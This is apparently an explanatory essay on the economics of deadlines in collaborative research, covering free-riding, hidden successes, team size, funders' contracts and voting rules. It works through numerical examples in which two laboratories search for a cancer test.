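Extra capacity is also more useful with a deadline. Without one, the maximum rate does not appear in the formula for effort, so two laboratories that each doubled their staff would search no faster. Under a full-effort deadline, they would use all the added capacity, and the best date would come earlier, at a little under five months.

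The number of partners affects the full-effort deadline most. For five laboratories with the same belief, costs and discount rate, it is only a little over three months. Each laboratory now has four others to wait for, and together they can do five units of work a year, so G rises quickly with the time left. Campbell and colleagues also found, in the main version of their model, that adding partners shortens the longest deadline under which everyone works at the maximum rate.

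By the end of those three months, the five partners have a 58 percent chance of having found the test. Without a deadline, they would have a 7 percent chance by then and would need more than four years to reach 58 percent. But the larger team must also give up more. It stops when it still believes the project has a 52 percent chance of being feasible, and its chance of eventual success is 15 percentage points lower than without a deadline. Each partner's expected gain rises from 0.534 to 0.537.

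Withholding information can also give partners less to wait for. Hörner and Skrzypacz mention a proposal by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir for a "black-out" phase, during which partners share nothing about what they have found. A laboratory that will not hear of its partner's results for some months has less reason to wait for them during that time. Bimpikis and colleagues showed that such a phase is the best policy within a certain class, but Hörner and Skrzypacz note that nobody has yet found the best way to control information in general.

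## What changes when partners can hide their successes?

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, a breakthrough ends the project at once, so nobody can keep one secret. Real laboratories can often keep a result secret for a while. Campbell and colleagues studied partners who have this option. They found that partners near a deadline hide their successes, which wastes time, but that with the right deadline the partners do better than they would if every success were public.

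### The model

Suppose the two laboratories now know that an early test for the cancer is possible. Each is looking for a marker, a substance in the blood that reveals the tumour. One marker is enough for a usable test, and a second makes the test more accurate. The first marker is worth α₁ to each laboratory, whichever finds it, and the second adds a smaller amount, α₂.

Returns often diminish like this when people gather evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011), has as its main application a group that must estimate an unknown quantity. If each measurement is as informative as everything the group knew at the start, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first measurement and to 1/3 after the second. The second measurement therefore reduces the error by a third as much as the first.

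A laboratory that works at rate e finds a marker at rate λe, at a cost of ce. As before, it cannot see how hard its partner works. In this model, each laboratory loses a fixed amount δ for every year before the test is launched, and neither discounts the future. Either laboratory can launch at any time, which ends the project and puts to use whatever both have found. If neither launches before the deadline T, the project ends then and any hidden markers are revealed. A laboratory can prove that it has found a marker, but not that it hasn't.

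In the example, a laboratory working at its maximum rate of 1 takes a year on average to find a marker (λ = 1). The first marker is worth 10 to each laboratory and the second is worth 3. Without any marker, the project is worth nothing. A unit of work costs 5, and delay costs each laboratory 0.6 a year. The figures below come from putting these numbers into the model.

Finding a second marker costs 5 on average and brings the finder only 3, so a laboratory stops working once it has a marker or learns that its partner has one. A second marker is worth 6 to the pair, which is more than the work costs.

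### Why would a successful laboratory keep quiet?

In *Time to Decide*, Campbell and colleagues explain the temptation to hide a success with a two-move game. The first player may already hold a piece of information. She can call for a decision, which reveals what she has, or wait and let the second player search. The second player will search only if she thinks the first probably has nothing, so a first player with information has a reason to wait and say nothing.

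The second player understands this, so when the first player is silent, she is less sure that her own work is needed. But when the players lose little by waiting, there is no equilibrium in which the first player always reveals what she has found. If she always did, her silence would prove that she had found nothing, and the second player would search as hard as possible. A first player who had found something would then do better to keep quiet.

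All this holds only if news of a success makes the others work less. Curello (2021) points out in *Incentives for Collective Innovation* that the opposite usually happens in games of strategic experimentation. A success there shows that the project is promising, so everyone is keener to continue and nobody wants to hide it.

In Curello's own model, partners improve a technology that they are using. A small improvement can leave all of them worse off, because it makes using the technology more rewarding and so they all do less research. If partners may discard an improvement instead of having to disclose it, they work harder and get higher payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium. The same holds if they can hide improvements, as long as they cannot secretly build on what they hide. The model has no deadline, so it supports the idea that secrecy can help a team but not the claim about deadlines.

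Rivals hide their successes because a disclosed result helps the competition. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms compete through two stages of research, and after a certain time no firm discloses an intermediate success. Each of the two laboratories, by contrast, hides its own marker because it wants the other to succeed.

### When both laboratories see every success

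Campbell and colleagues compare secrecy with a benchmark in which success is public. In that benchmark, the partners work at a low, steady rate until the deadline is near. The project ends when either laboratory finds a marker, because neither would look for a second.

As before, the low rate is the one at which waiting costs as much as it saves. Each year that a laboratory puts off a unit of work saves it λe × c, because the partner may succeed first, and costs it λδ in delay. The two are equal when

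e = δ/c.

In the example this is 0.12, so each laboratory works at 12 percent of its capacity and the first marker takes 4.2 years on average.

Near the deadline, a laboratory has another reason to work, because the project may end with nothing. Suppose both laboratories will work at the maximum rate for the remaining time Δ. With the example's numbers, the gain from succeeding now instead of carrying on is

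10e^(−2Δ) + 2.8(1 − e^(−2Δ)).

The first term is the value lost if the deadline arrives without a marker, times the chance that it does. The second is the expected cost of the work and delay that a success would avoid. A laboratory works at full effort if the two terms add up to at least 5, so the full-effort deadline is 0.59 years, or about seven months.

A deadline never makes the partners better off in this benchmark. With a deadline of seven months or more, a laboratory is indifferent at the start between working and waiting, so its position is worth 5, which is the 10 it would have after a success minus the 5 that a success costs to produce.

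### Hard work and silence, or slow work and candour

Suppose that when a laboratory finds a marker, only that laboratory knows. If the deadline is close, a laboratory that has found a marker stops working and doesn't tell anyone, while one that hasn't works at the maximum rate.

When partners hide their successes, a laboratory that has not yet found a marker can no longer save itself work by waiting. If successes were public, it could put off work in the hope that news from its partner would make the work unnecessary, but now no such news will arrive before the deadline. A marker found in March and one found in November both go into use on the same day, so the laboratory only has to consider how much its marker will add on that day.

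This depends on φ, the probability that its partner still has nothing at the deadline. A marker adds α₁ if it is the only one and α₂ if it is the second, so the laboratory is willing to work as long as

λ[φα₁ + (1 − φ)α₂] ≥ c.

In the example, φ must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. The probability that a laboratory working at full effort has still found nothing after t years is e^(−t), which falls to 2/7 after 1.25 years (fifteen months). This threshold, X, is the full-effort deadline when success is private. It is more than twice as long as the deadline under public success, and Campbell and colleagues proved that X is always the longer of the two.

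The other threshold, Y, is the longest a successful laboratory would be willing to wait. A laboratory that has a marker on the first day and waits until the deadline gets a second one with probability 5/7, and this chance is worth 2.14 to it. It loses 0.6 for each year of delay, which cancels the gain after 3.57 years, or about forty-three months.

These thresholds divide the possible deadlines into three ranges. If the deadline is fifteen months or less, unsuccessful laboratories work at the maximum rate throughout, and successful ones don't disclose their success.

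If the deadline is between fifteen and forty-three months away, successful laboratories still hide their successes, but a later deadline no longer increases the total amount of work. An unsuccessful laboratory does the same 1.25 units of work over a longer period. If it did more, its partner would be so likely to have a marker by the deadline that the last units of work would not be worth doing.

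In the model, the laboratories can schedule this work in different ways, as long as enough of it comes late. Otherwise, a laboratory that succeeded early would have too little to gain by waiting and would launch. With a forty-three-month deadline, both laboratories could start at a fifth of their maximum rate and build up to seven-tenths, or do nothing for twenty-eight months and then work at the maximum rate for the last fifteen.

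When the deadline is more than forty-three months away, the laboratories begin as they would if successes were public. Each works at 12 percent of capacity and launches as soon as it finds a marker. Neither gains by hiding a marker, because a partner working so slowly would add only 0.36 a year, less than the 0.6 lost to delay. If neither has found a marker by forty-three months before the deadline, they stop being open about successes and behave as they would in a new project of that length.

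This is the only kind of symmetric equilibrium in the model, apart from those in which both laboratories stop at an earlier date that they enforce on themselves. It assumes that delay does fairly little harm, which in the example means a loss of less than about 0.86 a year. If the loss is larger, a successful laboratory no longer waits until the end. After a period of silence, laboratories with a marker start launching at random moments, at a rate that keeps the other laboratory's belief constant. Campbell and colleagues report that their results on welfare and deadlines also hold in this case.

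### Why secrecy can make both better off

The table compares private and public success in the example. The second and third columns are for private success, and the third shows the value of the test before subtracting the costs of work and delay.

| Deadline | Average length of project | Expected value of the test to each laboratory | Net value per laboratory, private success | Net value per laboratory, public success |
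|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 months | 6.79 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| One year | 12 months | 9.85 | 6.08 | 5.00 |
| Fifteen months (X) | 15 months | 10.71 | 6.39 | 5.00 |
| Two years | 24 months | 10.71 | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| Forty-three months (Y) | 43 months | 10.71 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Five years | 45 months | 10.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| None | 50 months | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The best deadline for the partners is X. Up to X, a later deadline leads to more work at full effort, which is worth more than the delay. Moving the deadline from X towards Y adds waiting but no more work. Beyond Y, the date doesn't affect the partners' expected payoff at the start.

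The gain at X comes from a larger reward for success. When success is public, a laboratory that finds the first marker gets 10 and the project ends. When success is private, a laboratory that finds a marker on the first day of a fifteen-month project can rest while its partner keeps working. It expects to gain another 2.14 from a second marker and lose 0.75 through delay, so its success is worth 11.39. Unsuccessful laboratories are again indifferent between working and resting, so their position is worth this reward minus 5, or 6.39. The whole gain of 1.39 comes from what a laboratory expects to earn by hiding an early success.

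Secrecy also has an opposing effect, because a laboratory that finds a marker may have found the second one, which is worth only 3. Campbell and colleagues showed that the larger reward always outweighs this risk if the partners choose the best deadline. They conclude that partners would be worse off if a rule or their own promise made them reveal every success.

In the best plan for the pair, both laboratories would work at the maximum rate until they had two markers between them and then launch immediately. Each would gain 7.40. The fifteen-month deadline therefore recovers nearly three-fifths of what the laboratories lose to free-riding, compared with about a ninth in the earlier example of a project that might be infeasible. The results differ partly because the examples use different numbers, and partly because the deadline in the earlier example could not raise the reward for success.

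The partners also have more room for error here than in the earlier example, where setting the deadline two weeks too early was enough to lose the whole gain. Any deadline from just over seven months to just under forty-three leaves them better off than no deadline, and a one-year deadline keeps more than three-quarters of the gain.

How much the laboratories gain depends heavily on the value of the second marker. If it were worth 4 instead of 3, the best deadline would be about twenty-one months and each laboratory would gain 2.26 from it. If it were worth 1.5, the best deadline would be under eleven months and the gain only 0.35. When a first success makes further ones nearly worthless, a team has little to gain from secrecy, because a laboratory that hides its success has almost nothing to wait for.

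Higher costs shorten X, because a laboratory needs to be more confident that its marker will be the first. Greater capacity also shortens it, because the partner is more likely to have succeeded by any given date. If both laboratories had twice the staff, they would reach the same point in seven and a half months. A higher success rate per unit of work can lengthen or shorten X, because it makes work more rewarding but also makes the partner more likely to have succeeded. The delay cost has no effect on X as long as it is low enough that successful laboratories keep quiet.

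These comparisons again leave out the asymmetric equilibrium. With no deadline, one laboratory could work at the maximum rate while the other did nothing, and the test would be ready after a year on average. The pair would gain 13.8, compared with 12.8 under the best deadline. But the idle laboratory would get 9.4 of this, and the working one would get 4.4, less than either gets when both search slowly.

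Partners can also be unaware of each other's successes when nobody is hiding them. Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021), in *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, studied teams in which each partner learns of the others' success only after a delay that nobody controls. They found that effort runs in cycles, alternating between maximum and lower levels.

### The price of silence

Under the fifteen-month deadline, the laboratories have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one marker. If they succeed, they find the first one after less than five months on average, and it then stays hidden for about 10.3 months.

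In 51 percent of cases, both laboratories succeed before the deadline. Neither knows that the other has succeeded, so both sit idle with a finished result, each hoping that the other will find one. This idle period lasts nearly seven months on average and benefits no one.

Patients would still usually get the test sooner with a deadline than without one. Without a deadline, the finder shares the first marker at once, but finding it takes 4.2 years on average, and the chance of a launch within fifteen months is only 26 percent. The deadline carries an 8 percent risk that the project ends with no test, whereas the open-ended search always succeeds eventually.

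The partners lose fairly little by hiding their successes. If both could be made to work at full effort for up to fifteen months and launch at the first success, each would gain 6.61 instead of 6.39. But if they could see each other's successes and had the same deadline, they would work at only 12 percent of capacity for the first eight months.

When the deadline is very short, the laboratories work at the maximum rate, e_max, anyway, so secrecy cannot make them work harder and only its disadvantages remain. Campbell and colleagues proved that public success is then better if a second success is not worth its costs to the team, which is the case when (2λα₂ − c)e_max < δ. The example does not meet this condition, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.6, but the table shows that public success is still slightly better with a six-month deadline.

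The proven condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It fits a team in which both partners look for the second success. When one laboratory hides a marker, only the other keeps working, so the second marker arrives half as fast while both laboratories keep losing from the delay. Over a year in this situation, the pair gains 6 on average from a second marker but loses 5 to the work and 1.2 to the delay. By this calculation, δ in the condition should be 2δ, and public success is better in the example under every deadline of up to seven months.

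The difference is never more than about 0.05 per laboratory, while making successes public under a fifteen-month deadline would leave each one 1.39 worse off. So if the partners can choose their own date, the argument for secrecy is much stronger than the argument against it. If someone else has imposed a very short deadline, they should agree to share everything immediately.

### Does the work expand to fill the time?

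C. Northcote Parkinson half-jokingly wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available, a remark now known as Parkinson's law. Campbell and colleagues derive two versions of it from their model. Under any deadline up to Y, the project takes all the time the partners have, because nobody launches early. Between X and Y, extra time produces nothing. With forty-three months instead of fifteen, the laboratories do the same amount of work and can expect a test of the same value, but each loses 1.39 more to the delay.

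The law breaks down beyond Y, where the project may end early. In the example, later deadlines still make it longer on average, from forty-three months up to fifty with no deadline. But this can reverse. If the second marker were worth 4, successful laboratories would be willing to keep quiet for up to five and a half years. A project with exactly that deadline would always run until the end, while one with no deadline would still take 4.2 years on average. Setting the date would then make the project longer. In general, this happens when

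α₂/α₁ > φ̄/(1 − φ̄),

where φ̄ is the belief at which an unsuccessful laboratory is just willing to work, 2/7 in the original example.

For a manager who wants quick results, a deadline may therefore be worse than none. A date near X brings the launch forward by years in the example, but a date near Y may delay it by giving a successful partner a reason to wait.

A tight deadline can also lead to a better product. The fifteen-month project produces a test worth 10.71 to each laboratory on average, while the open-ended one always produces a test worth 10, because secrecy lets the laboratories end up with two markers, whereas the open-ended search stops at the first. The tight deadline leads to a better product when α₂/α₁ exceeds the square of φ̄/(1 − φ̄).

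The fifteen-month project is riskier than the slow search, which the average doesn't show. It ends with two markers in 51 percent of cases, one in 41 percent and none in 8 percent. Someone who mainly needs a working test, and cares little about accuracy, may prefer the certainty of the slow search. If the second marker were worth only 1.5, the test would be worth 8.8 on average under the partners' best deadline, well below the 10 they would get by taking their time. The partners would still prefer the deadline because it saves them years, but a funder who cared only about the quality of the test would not.

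A team that free-rides can even produce too much. If the second marker is worth 2.7, the pair would do best to stop after finding the first, but under their best deadline they find 1.37 markers on average. Each laboratory keeps working because it doesn't know that the other has already found one.

### Larger teams

If a third laboratory joins and a third marker is worth 1 to each partner, the longest deadline that keeps everyone at full effort falls from fifteen months to six and a half. In a larger team, a laboratory that has not yet succeeded is more likely to be producing a second or third marker instead of the first, so it will work only if the others have had less time to succeed.

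Under the full-effort deadline for a team of three, each laboratory can expect a net gain of 6.84, compared with 6.39 in a team of two. But the chance of finding at least one marker is lower, at 81 percent compared with 92. With no deadline, the same comparison as before shows that each of the three laboratories works at 6 percent of capacity. The average wait is then 5.6 years, compared with 4.2 for a team of two, so the larger team again takes longer without a deadline.

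Adding a partner can lengthen or shorten the longest possible period of silence. If a third marker is worth nothing, the period falls from forty-three months to thirty-nine, because the partners together do less work that a successful laboratory could benefit from. If the third marker is worth as much as the second, the period rises to fifty-six months. Partners may therefore hide results for longer in a team whose members all bring something new.

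Campbell and colleagues also considered partners who would each be willing to find two markers, but not three. They again found that partners work hard and reveal nothing under a short deadline, even after their first success, but work slowly and reveal each success at once when there is no deadline. The researchers expect the cases in between to look similar, but have not proved it.

### Could someone else break the silence?

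The pure waste in this model occurs when both laboratories have succeeded but neither knows that the other has. A moderator who does no research could prevent it. Each laboratory would report its marker to her in confidence, and she would launch the test once she had heard from both. With a fifteen-month deadline, this would raise each laboratory's net gain from 6.39 to 6.56.

With such a moderator, the laboratories may not need a deadline. If she commits to waiting for both reports, neither laboratory can leave the work to the other, and there is an equilibrium in which both work at the maximum rate until they succeed. Each would gain 7.10, close to the 7.40 from the best possible plan. An approaching deadline could even weaken their effort, because the project would then have another way to end.

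However, the moderator must not care too much about the laboratories' costs. After one report, a moderator who valued the test as a laboratory does, but bore only her own delay cost, would wait, because the other laboratory's work would bring her 3 a year at a cost of 0.6. A moderator who wanted the best for the pair would launch immediately, because in the example the pair loses slightly from every further month. The laboratories would foresee the immediate launch, so a successful laboratory would not report to her or to its partner. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a moderator with interests of her own gets more information from the team than a benevolent one.

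Payments can also help, but a simple bonus for each success may backfire because it makes unsuccessful partners work harder, which gives successful ones more reason to hide their success. A payment that shrinks with every month before the launch encourages partners both to work and to disclose successes, because it acts like a higher cost of delay. In the example, a reward that fell by 4.4 a year would raise each laboratory's total cost of delay to 5 a year. Both would then work at full capacity even without a deadline, and launch at the first success, after six months on average.

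This works only if the first success is worth more than twice what it costs to produce. Otherwise, a partner facing such a steep penalty would rather end the project immediately with nothing. In the example, the first marker is worth exactly twice its cost, so the laboratories would be only just willing to begin.

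## For which kinds of project does the result hold?

In the two laboratories' case, the right deadline makes the partners work harder. It also leaves them slightly better off if the project may be infeasible, and much better off if they can hide their successes. This case assumes that the laboratories' costs do not depend on how fast they work, that a failure never brings them closer to success, and that both have the same deadline. When these assumptions change one at a time, a deadline mostly still makes the partners work harder, but it often no longer leaves them better off.

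### When hurrying costs extra

In Külpmann's model, where cost rises with the square of effort, time has a value of its own, because slower work is cheaper.

Suppose two partners know that a project is feasible, and each unit of work has the same chance of success however much they have already done. (Rolling a die for a six is like this.) A breakthrough is worth 1 to each partner, a partner working at rate a pays a² a year, and neither discounts the future. Let V be what a partner can expect from carrying on with τ years left. A breakthrough now would gain it 1 − V, while working slightly faster adds to its yearly cost at the rate 2a. It therefore chooses

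a = (1 − V)/2.

V grows with the time left at the rate 2a(1 − V) − a², which equals 3a². Solving for effort gives

a = 1/(2 + 1.5τ).

With a two-year deadline, each partner starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.5 at the end. Effort rises partly because there is less and less later help to wait for, and partly because there are fewer months over which to spread the remaining work. Even partners who followed the best plan for the pair would speed up, from 0.33 to 1. (This figure uses Külpmann's equation for the team's combined effort. His equation for one partner's effort in the best plan seems to have lost a factor of n.)

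Külpmann takes the deadline as given and does not ask which date would be best, but his assumptions are enough to work out what different dates are worth to the partners in this example.

| Deadline | Starting effort of each partner | Success within a year | Eventual success | Expected gain per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.29 | 53% | 53% | 0.43 |
| Two years | 0.20 | 38% | 71% | 0.60 |
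| Four years | 0.13 | 24% | 84% | 0.75 |
| Ten years | 0.06 | 12% | 94% | 0.88 |

A shorter deadline still makes the partners work harder and succeed sooner, but it always leaves them worse off, even if they are impatient. At a discount rate of 10 percent, each partner's expected payoff is 0.56 with a two-year deadline and 0.70 with no deadline.

Doubt about whether the project is feasible does not necessarily change this. The two laboratories gained from their deadline only because it reduced the work they wasted on an infeasible project. With Külpmann's costs and no discounting, a shorter deadline leaves the partners worse off whatever their starting belief, because they lose little by working slowly, even when the work is wasted. This argument leaves open whether a shorter deadline could help partners who are both unsure and impatient.

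The effect of team size also changes. Five partners with a two-year deadline would each start at 0.09, for a combined rate of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for two. Külpmann finds that total effort rises with the number of partners whenever the hazard rate is constant. So the earlier finding that larger teams do less work in total depends on how much harder people find it to work faster, which a manager would need to know about the team.

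### When each failure brings success closer

The laboratories' hazard rate falls with each failure, but in other projects it rises. Külpmann's example is a legal team looking for a particular file in a room full of documents. If the file is in one of 100 boxes, the first box has a 1 in 100 chance of containing it. After 90 boxes without success, the next has a 1 in 10 chance.

This reverses the past-effort effect. A lawyer who searches ten boxes today makes her colleague's search more rewarding tomorrow, so the colleague will do more. That gives the first lawyer a reason to start early and partly offsets the temptation to leave the work to others. Külpmann concludes that larger teams suit projects of this kind, and smaller teams suit those where failure is discouraging.

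A deadline can destroy this advantage. Suppose the costs are the same as in the previous example, but the hazard rate starts at only 0.1 and rises by 1 with each unit of work the pair has done. With a one-year deadline, each partner starts working at a rate of 0.31 and the project has a 25 percent chance of success. With a six-month deadline, each starts at 0.10 and the chance is 1.5 percent.

Early work on such a project is mainly preparation. Partners who do not expect to reach the stage where work can bring success have little reason to prepare for it, so a deadline that is too close makes them give up instead of hurrying. In this example, extra time starts to slow them down only after about fifteen months. With two years, each partner starts at 0.29 and their chance of success is 76 percent.

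Külpmann suggests that managers can sometimes turn a discouraging project into an encouraging one by changing what counts as success. The two laboratories could agree that the project succeeds if they either find a test or rule out every reasonable approach. Each failed candidate would then bring them closer to finishing. Calling a thorough negative result a success would not by itself change what the laboratories gain from their work, so the result must also be worth something to them, for instance because a funder pays for it.

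### When everyone knows how much work is left

Some joint projects involve no luck. For example, partners building a shared database may know how many records they need to enter. In *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, Georgiadis (2017) studied partners who must do a known total amount of work and receive a prize when they finish.

Suppose two partners need to do 2 units between them. The prize is worth 1 to each, a partner working at rate a pays a²/2 a year, and both discount the future at 10 percent. Georgiadis's formulas give these results:

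| | Time to finish | Expected gain per partner |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 4.5 years | 0.550 |
| Deadline of two and a half years | 2.5 years | 0.603 |
| Best plan for the pair | 2.5 years | 0.603 |

Here the deadline recovers almost everything that the partners lose to free-riding. For the two laboratories looking for a blood test it recovered only about a ninth, because it sometimes ended a search that would have succeeded later. Partners who know how much work is left can choose a date they are sure to meet. (Georgiadis describes Bonatti and Hörner's model as one in which the right deadline also achieves the best outcome. In the laboratories' example it achieves full effort, but it stops the work too soon.)

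A small inefficiency remains if the partners can see how much work the team has done. Partners work harder as the finish gets closer, so each does a little extra early on to encourage the other. With the two-and-a-half-year deadline, each partner's effort rises from 0.37 to 0.43, whereas under the best plan it would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. Georgiadis shows that no deadline removes this front-loading while progress is visible. If the partners do not check the total until the deadline, extra early work cannot influence the other's later effort, and the right deadline can achieve the best outcome exactly.

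Front-loading may matter very little in practice. In the example, it changes the partners' gain only in the fourth decimal place. At the same discount rate, it would add only about 2 percent to the cost of the work even for a very large team with a ten-year deadline.

Hiding progress is also risky because partners who cannot see each other working may each expect the other to do nothing. A partner who expected no help would still find it worthwhile to do all the work alone if the deadline were two and a half years, but not if it were two years. The shorter deadline lowers each partner's payoff by only 0.01 if both work, but it creates a second equilibrium in which neither does.

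Külpmann gives an example in which uncertainty removes this risk. Two patient partners have one year to finish a project that needs either 0.9 or 1.1 units of work. If they know it needs 1.1, there is an equilibrium in which neither works. If they know only that 0.9 is four times as likely as 1.1, they do enough work for either case in the only symmetric equilibrium.

Georgiadis also found that a progress check can serve as a deadline. In his model, partners receive the prize only once they observe that the work is complete. If they agree to check on one date and then not again for a long time, each wants to finish by the first check, because narrowly missing it would mean a long wait for the prize.

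### Partners who gain nothing by finishing early

Schiavone and colleagues studied artificial agents that share a fixed task. Each agent would rather do a unit of work than let the task fail, but gains nothing from finishing the task early.

Suppose two agents have 20 steps to do 6 units of work. Each can do one unit per step and would rather do all 6 alone than let the task fail. Under the paper's rules, both do nothing for 14 steps. With 6 steps left, neither could finish alone if they waited any longer, so both work once. Each now knows that the other is willing to work. Together they can do the remaining 4 units in two steps, so they rest for three steps and finish in the last two.

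Without a firm deadline, such agents never do the task. The two laboratories would also do nothing if they stopped discounting the future, because their effort without a deadline is proportional to the discount rate. Georgiadis's partners still finish without a deadline, after four and a half years, because they want the prize sooner. A deadline is therefore essential only if partners are extremely patient, but they waste any extra time it allows.

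In the paper's analysis, an agent contributes only if it would be willing to do the whole task alone. If the task is too large for any one agent, nobody starts, even when the group could easily finish it together. A deadline doesn't solve this, because each agent assumes that nobody else will help.

Schiavone and colleagues also trained four software agents by trial and error on repeated versions of the task. Two of the agents were willing to do all the work alone and two were not. The agents soon learned to finish at the last possible step. The two willing agents each did about half of the work, and the others did very little. When the researchers cut the effort required for each agent's first unit of work by 90 percent, the less willing agents contributed more. An easy way to show willingness may therefore help such a group more than changing the deadline.

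### Several stages and a funder who pays

*Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022) studies a project with two milestones, either of which may be impossible. A funder hires identical workers and cannot see their effort, but can see who reaches each milestone and pay that person a bonus. The deadlines are part of the contract.

It helps to begin with a single milestone. Because only the finder is paid a bonus, a worker no longer gains from a colleague's success. But a worker can still gain by delaying, because the bonus has to grow as the project starts to look less promising, and a worker who has secretly rested is more hopeful than the funder thinks. To prevent this, the funder must pay more than the cost of the work from the start. (Moroni calls the excess a "procrastination rent", although this kind of delay does not require a partner.)

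Each month added at the end raises the bonuses for all earlier months, because it gives workers another month into which they can postpone work. The funder therefore stops the project early. If T̄ is the efficient length of the project with n workers, the funder chooses

T* = nT̄/(n + 1).

If a funder values the blood test at 2, its combined value to the two laboratories, the efficient contract length is twenty months. The funder would stop after just over thirteen, which lowers the chance of success from 77 percent to 71 percent. If nobody discounts the future, the bonus for finding the test on the first day is 0.44 under the shorter contract and 0.58 under the longer one, though 0.31 would cover the expected cost of that day's work.

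The laboratories' own best deadline was ten months. A funder can let the project run longer because it can reward only the partner who finds the solution. With more workers, the deadline gets closer to the efficient one.

Free-riding returns when a project has a second milestone, because once anyone reaches the first, everyone can start on the second and earn bonuses there. Each worker is therefore tempted to leave the first milestone to the others. In Moroni's best contract, a worker who reaches the first milestone gets more time on the second than one who does not. The extra time is a better reward than cash because it also produces more research.

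In the best contract, the time each worker gets for the second stage depends on who reached the first milestone and when, so there is no common deadline. The funder may also give identical workers different amounts of time on the first milestone, since a worker who expects less help from a colleague has less reason to wait. The funder would get less for its money by setting a single date for everyone, though that would be simpler and might seem fairer.

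The result depends on doubt about whether the milestones are possible. If everyone knew that both milestones were possible, the funder could get efficient effort without paying anyone more than the cost of the work, and would gain nothing by stopping early.

### Rival approaches

Organisations sometimes let two teams develop competing solutions before choosing one. *Fostering collaboration* (Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2025) gives the example of Telstar, where two teams of fifty people worked on different software platforms. Managers eventually chose one platform, and both teams then worked on it.

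In their model, a manager must choose between two projects at a deadline. Each team wants its own project to win and can divide its time between the two. Effort is no burden to the teams, so there is no free-riding for a deadline to reduce, and both work at full capacity whatever the date. However, half of their work is wasted on a project that the manager will not use.

If the manager picks the better project at the deadline, each team works only on its own project until then. Suppose that adding a second team to a project raises its value by 1 a year, and that luck moves each project's value up or down by about 1 over a year (one standard deviation). After a year of competition, the better project is worth 0.56 more on average than a single team's project would be. Picking a favourite at the start and putting both teams on it would have added 1. Competition is better than this only if the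 deadline is less than about four months away.

Deb and colleagues show that the best rule combines both. The manager announces in advance how far ahead a project must be to win. This required lead shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches. The first project to reach it wins permanently, and both teams work on it for the remaining time. The choice is sometimes wrong, because the losing project might have overtaken the winner by the deadline.

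Competition comes first because the manager can learn from it only while the choice is still open. As the deadline gets closer, there is less left to learn, so a smaller lead is enough for the manager to unite the teams. With a later deadline, the required lead is larger at every date, so the manager has a reason to wait for clearer evidence.

The manager has to be able to keep this promise. If the teams suspect that the manager will reconsider at the deadline, each goes back to its own project, and they don't collaborate in the time that remains.

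### Agreement that needs everyone's consent

A deadline can also help partners who do no work while they wait. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studied two groups that must both approve a project before they know which of them will benefit. In one of his examples, two drug companies are racing to develop a medicine. Both might pay to lobby for longer patents while the race is open, but the loser would not pay once the winner was known.

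His main example is a railway through two regions, which would lead a firm to build a factory in one of them. Suppose the railway costs each region 0.3 and the factory is worth 1 to the region that gets it. Region A has a 60 percent chance of getting the factory. If the firm chooses A, it will announce this at a random time, after a year on average. If it chooses B, it will say nothing before the vote. Neither region discounts the future.

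As months pass without news, region B becomes more hopeful and region A less hopeful. Region A supports the railway until its chance of getting the factory falls to 30 percent, which takes fifteen months. Region B waits until then, because an announcement in the meantime would let it avoid paying for A's factory. After fifteen months without news, B votes in favour, since A is about to withdraw its support.

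The railway then has a 57 percent chance of approval, and the regions' combined expected gain is 0.23, all of it for B. If they had to vote immediately, both would vote for it and their combined gain would be 0.40, with 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. A deadline helps here because it stops the regions from learning something that would end their agreement.

Some legislatures do the reverse and require a minimum waiting time between a proposal and the final vote. In the example, a minimum of less than fifteen months would change nothing, because region B waits that long anyway. A longer one would prevent the railway from being built. Ginzburg proves more generally that a minimum waiting time is never the best rule in his model, while a deadline often is.

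The result has exceptions. A deadline has no effect if both groups would approve the project immediately. If the project is costly and the group that loses hope is small enough, having no deadline is better, because the larger group's gain from waiting matters more. In the railway example, this happens if fewer than 30 percent of the people live in region A.

The argument against waiting also depends on what the groups learn. Here, they can learn only who wins and who loses, and the total benefit is the same either way. If the groups had been waiting to find out whether the railway was safe, a delay could have saved both from a bad project.

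### The projects compared

The table lists these projects together with the laboratories' earlier cases.

| Type of project | Effect of a deadline on effort | Effect on value |
|---|---|---|
| May be infeasible; everyone sees a success | Raises it | Small gain to the partners at the right date, but less chance of eventual success |
| Feasible; everyone sees a success | Raises it | No gain to the partners |
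| Feasible; partners can hide a success | Raises it | Clear gain to the partners at the right date |
| Feasible; fast work costs more; constant hazard rate | Raises it, most of all near the end | Loss to the partners, though outsiders may value the speed |
| Fast work costs more; rising hazard rate | Lowers it sharply if the date is too early | Large loss if the date is too early |
| Known amount of work; partners want the prize soon | Raises it | Recovers nearly all the loss from free-riding in the example |
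| Known amount of work; no gain from finishing early | Work starts only when the deadline is close | Without a deadline, nobody does the task |
| Uncertain milestones; a funder pays bonuses | Makes full effort cheaper to pay for | The funder gains by stopping before the efficient date, and individual dates work best in the second stage |
| Rival approaches; a manager must choose one | No change in the total, but a later date can prolong competition | More time allows a better choice and more joint work |
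| Approval by two groups with opposed interests | No work involved; the groups wait less for news | Often a gain, whereas a minimum waiting time is never the best rule |

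## Will the deadline be kept when it arrives?

The ten-month deadline works only if both laboratories believe they will really stop. But if the date arrives without a breakthrough, neither will want to stop, because at a belief of 0.43 the project is still worth pursuing.

At the start, the deadline is worth about 0.007 to each laboratory, on a scale where a breakthrough is worth 1. At the deadline, carrying on is worth about 0.13 to each, even if they go back to the slow pace they would keep with no deadline. If the project is feasible, each can expect 0.42 from continuing. If it is infeasible, each wastes 0.085. Weighting these by the belief gives 0.43 × 0.42 − 0.57 × 0.085, or 0.13. The temptation to break the promise is therefore about eighteen times as large as the gain from making it, although it arises in only 35 percent of cases. (The figures for the laboratories in this section again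 come from the assumptions of the models, not from the papers.)

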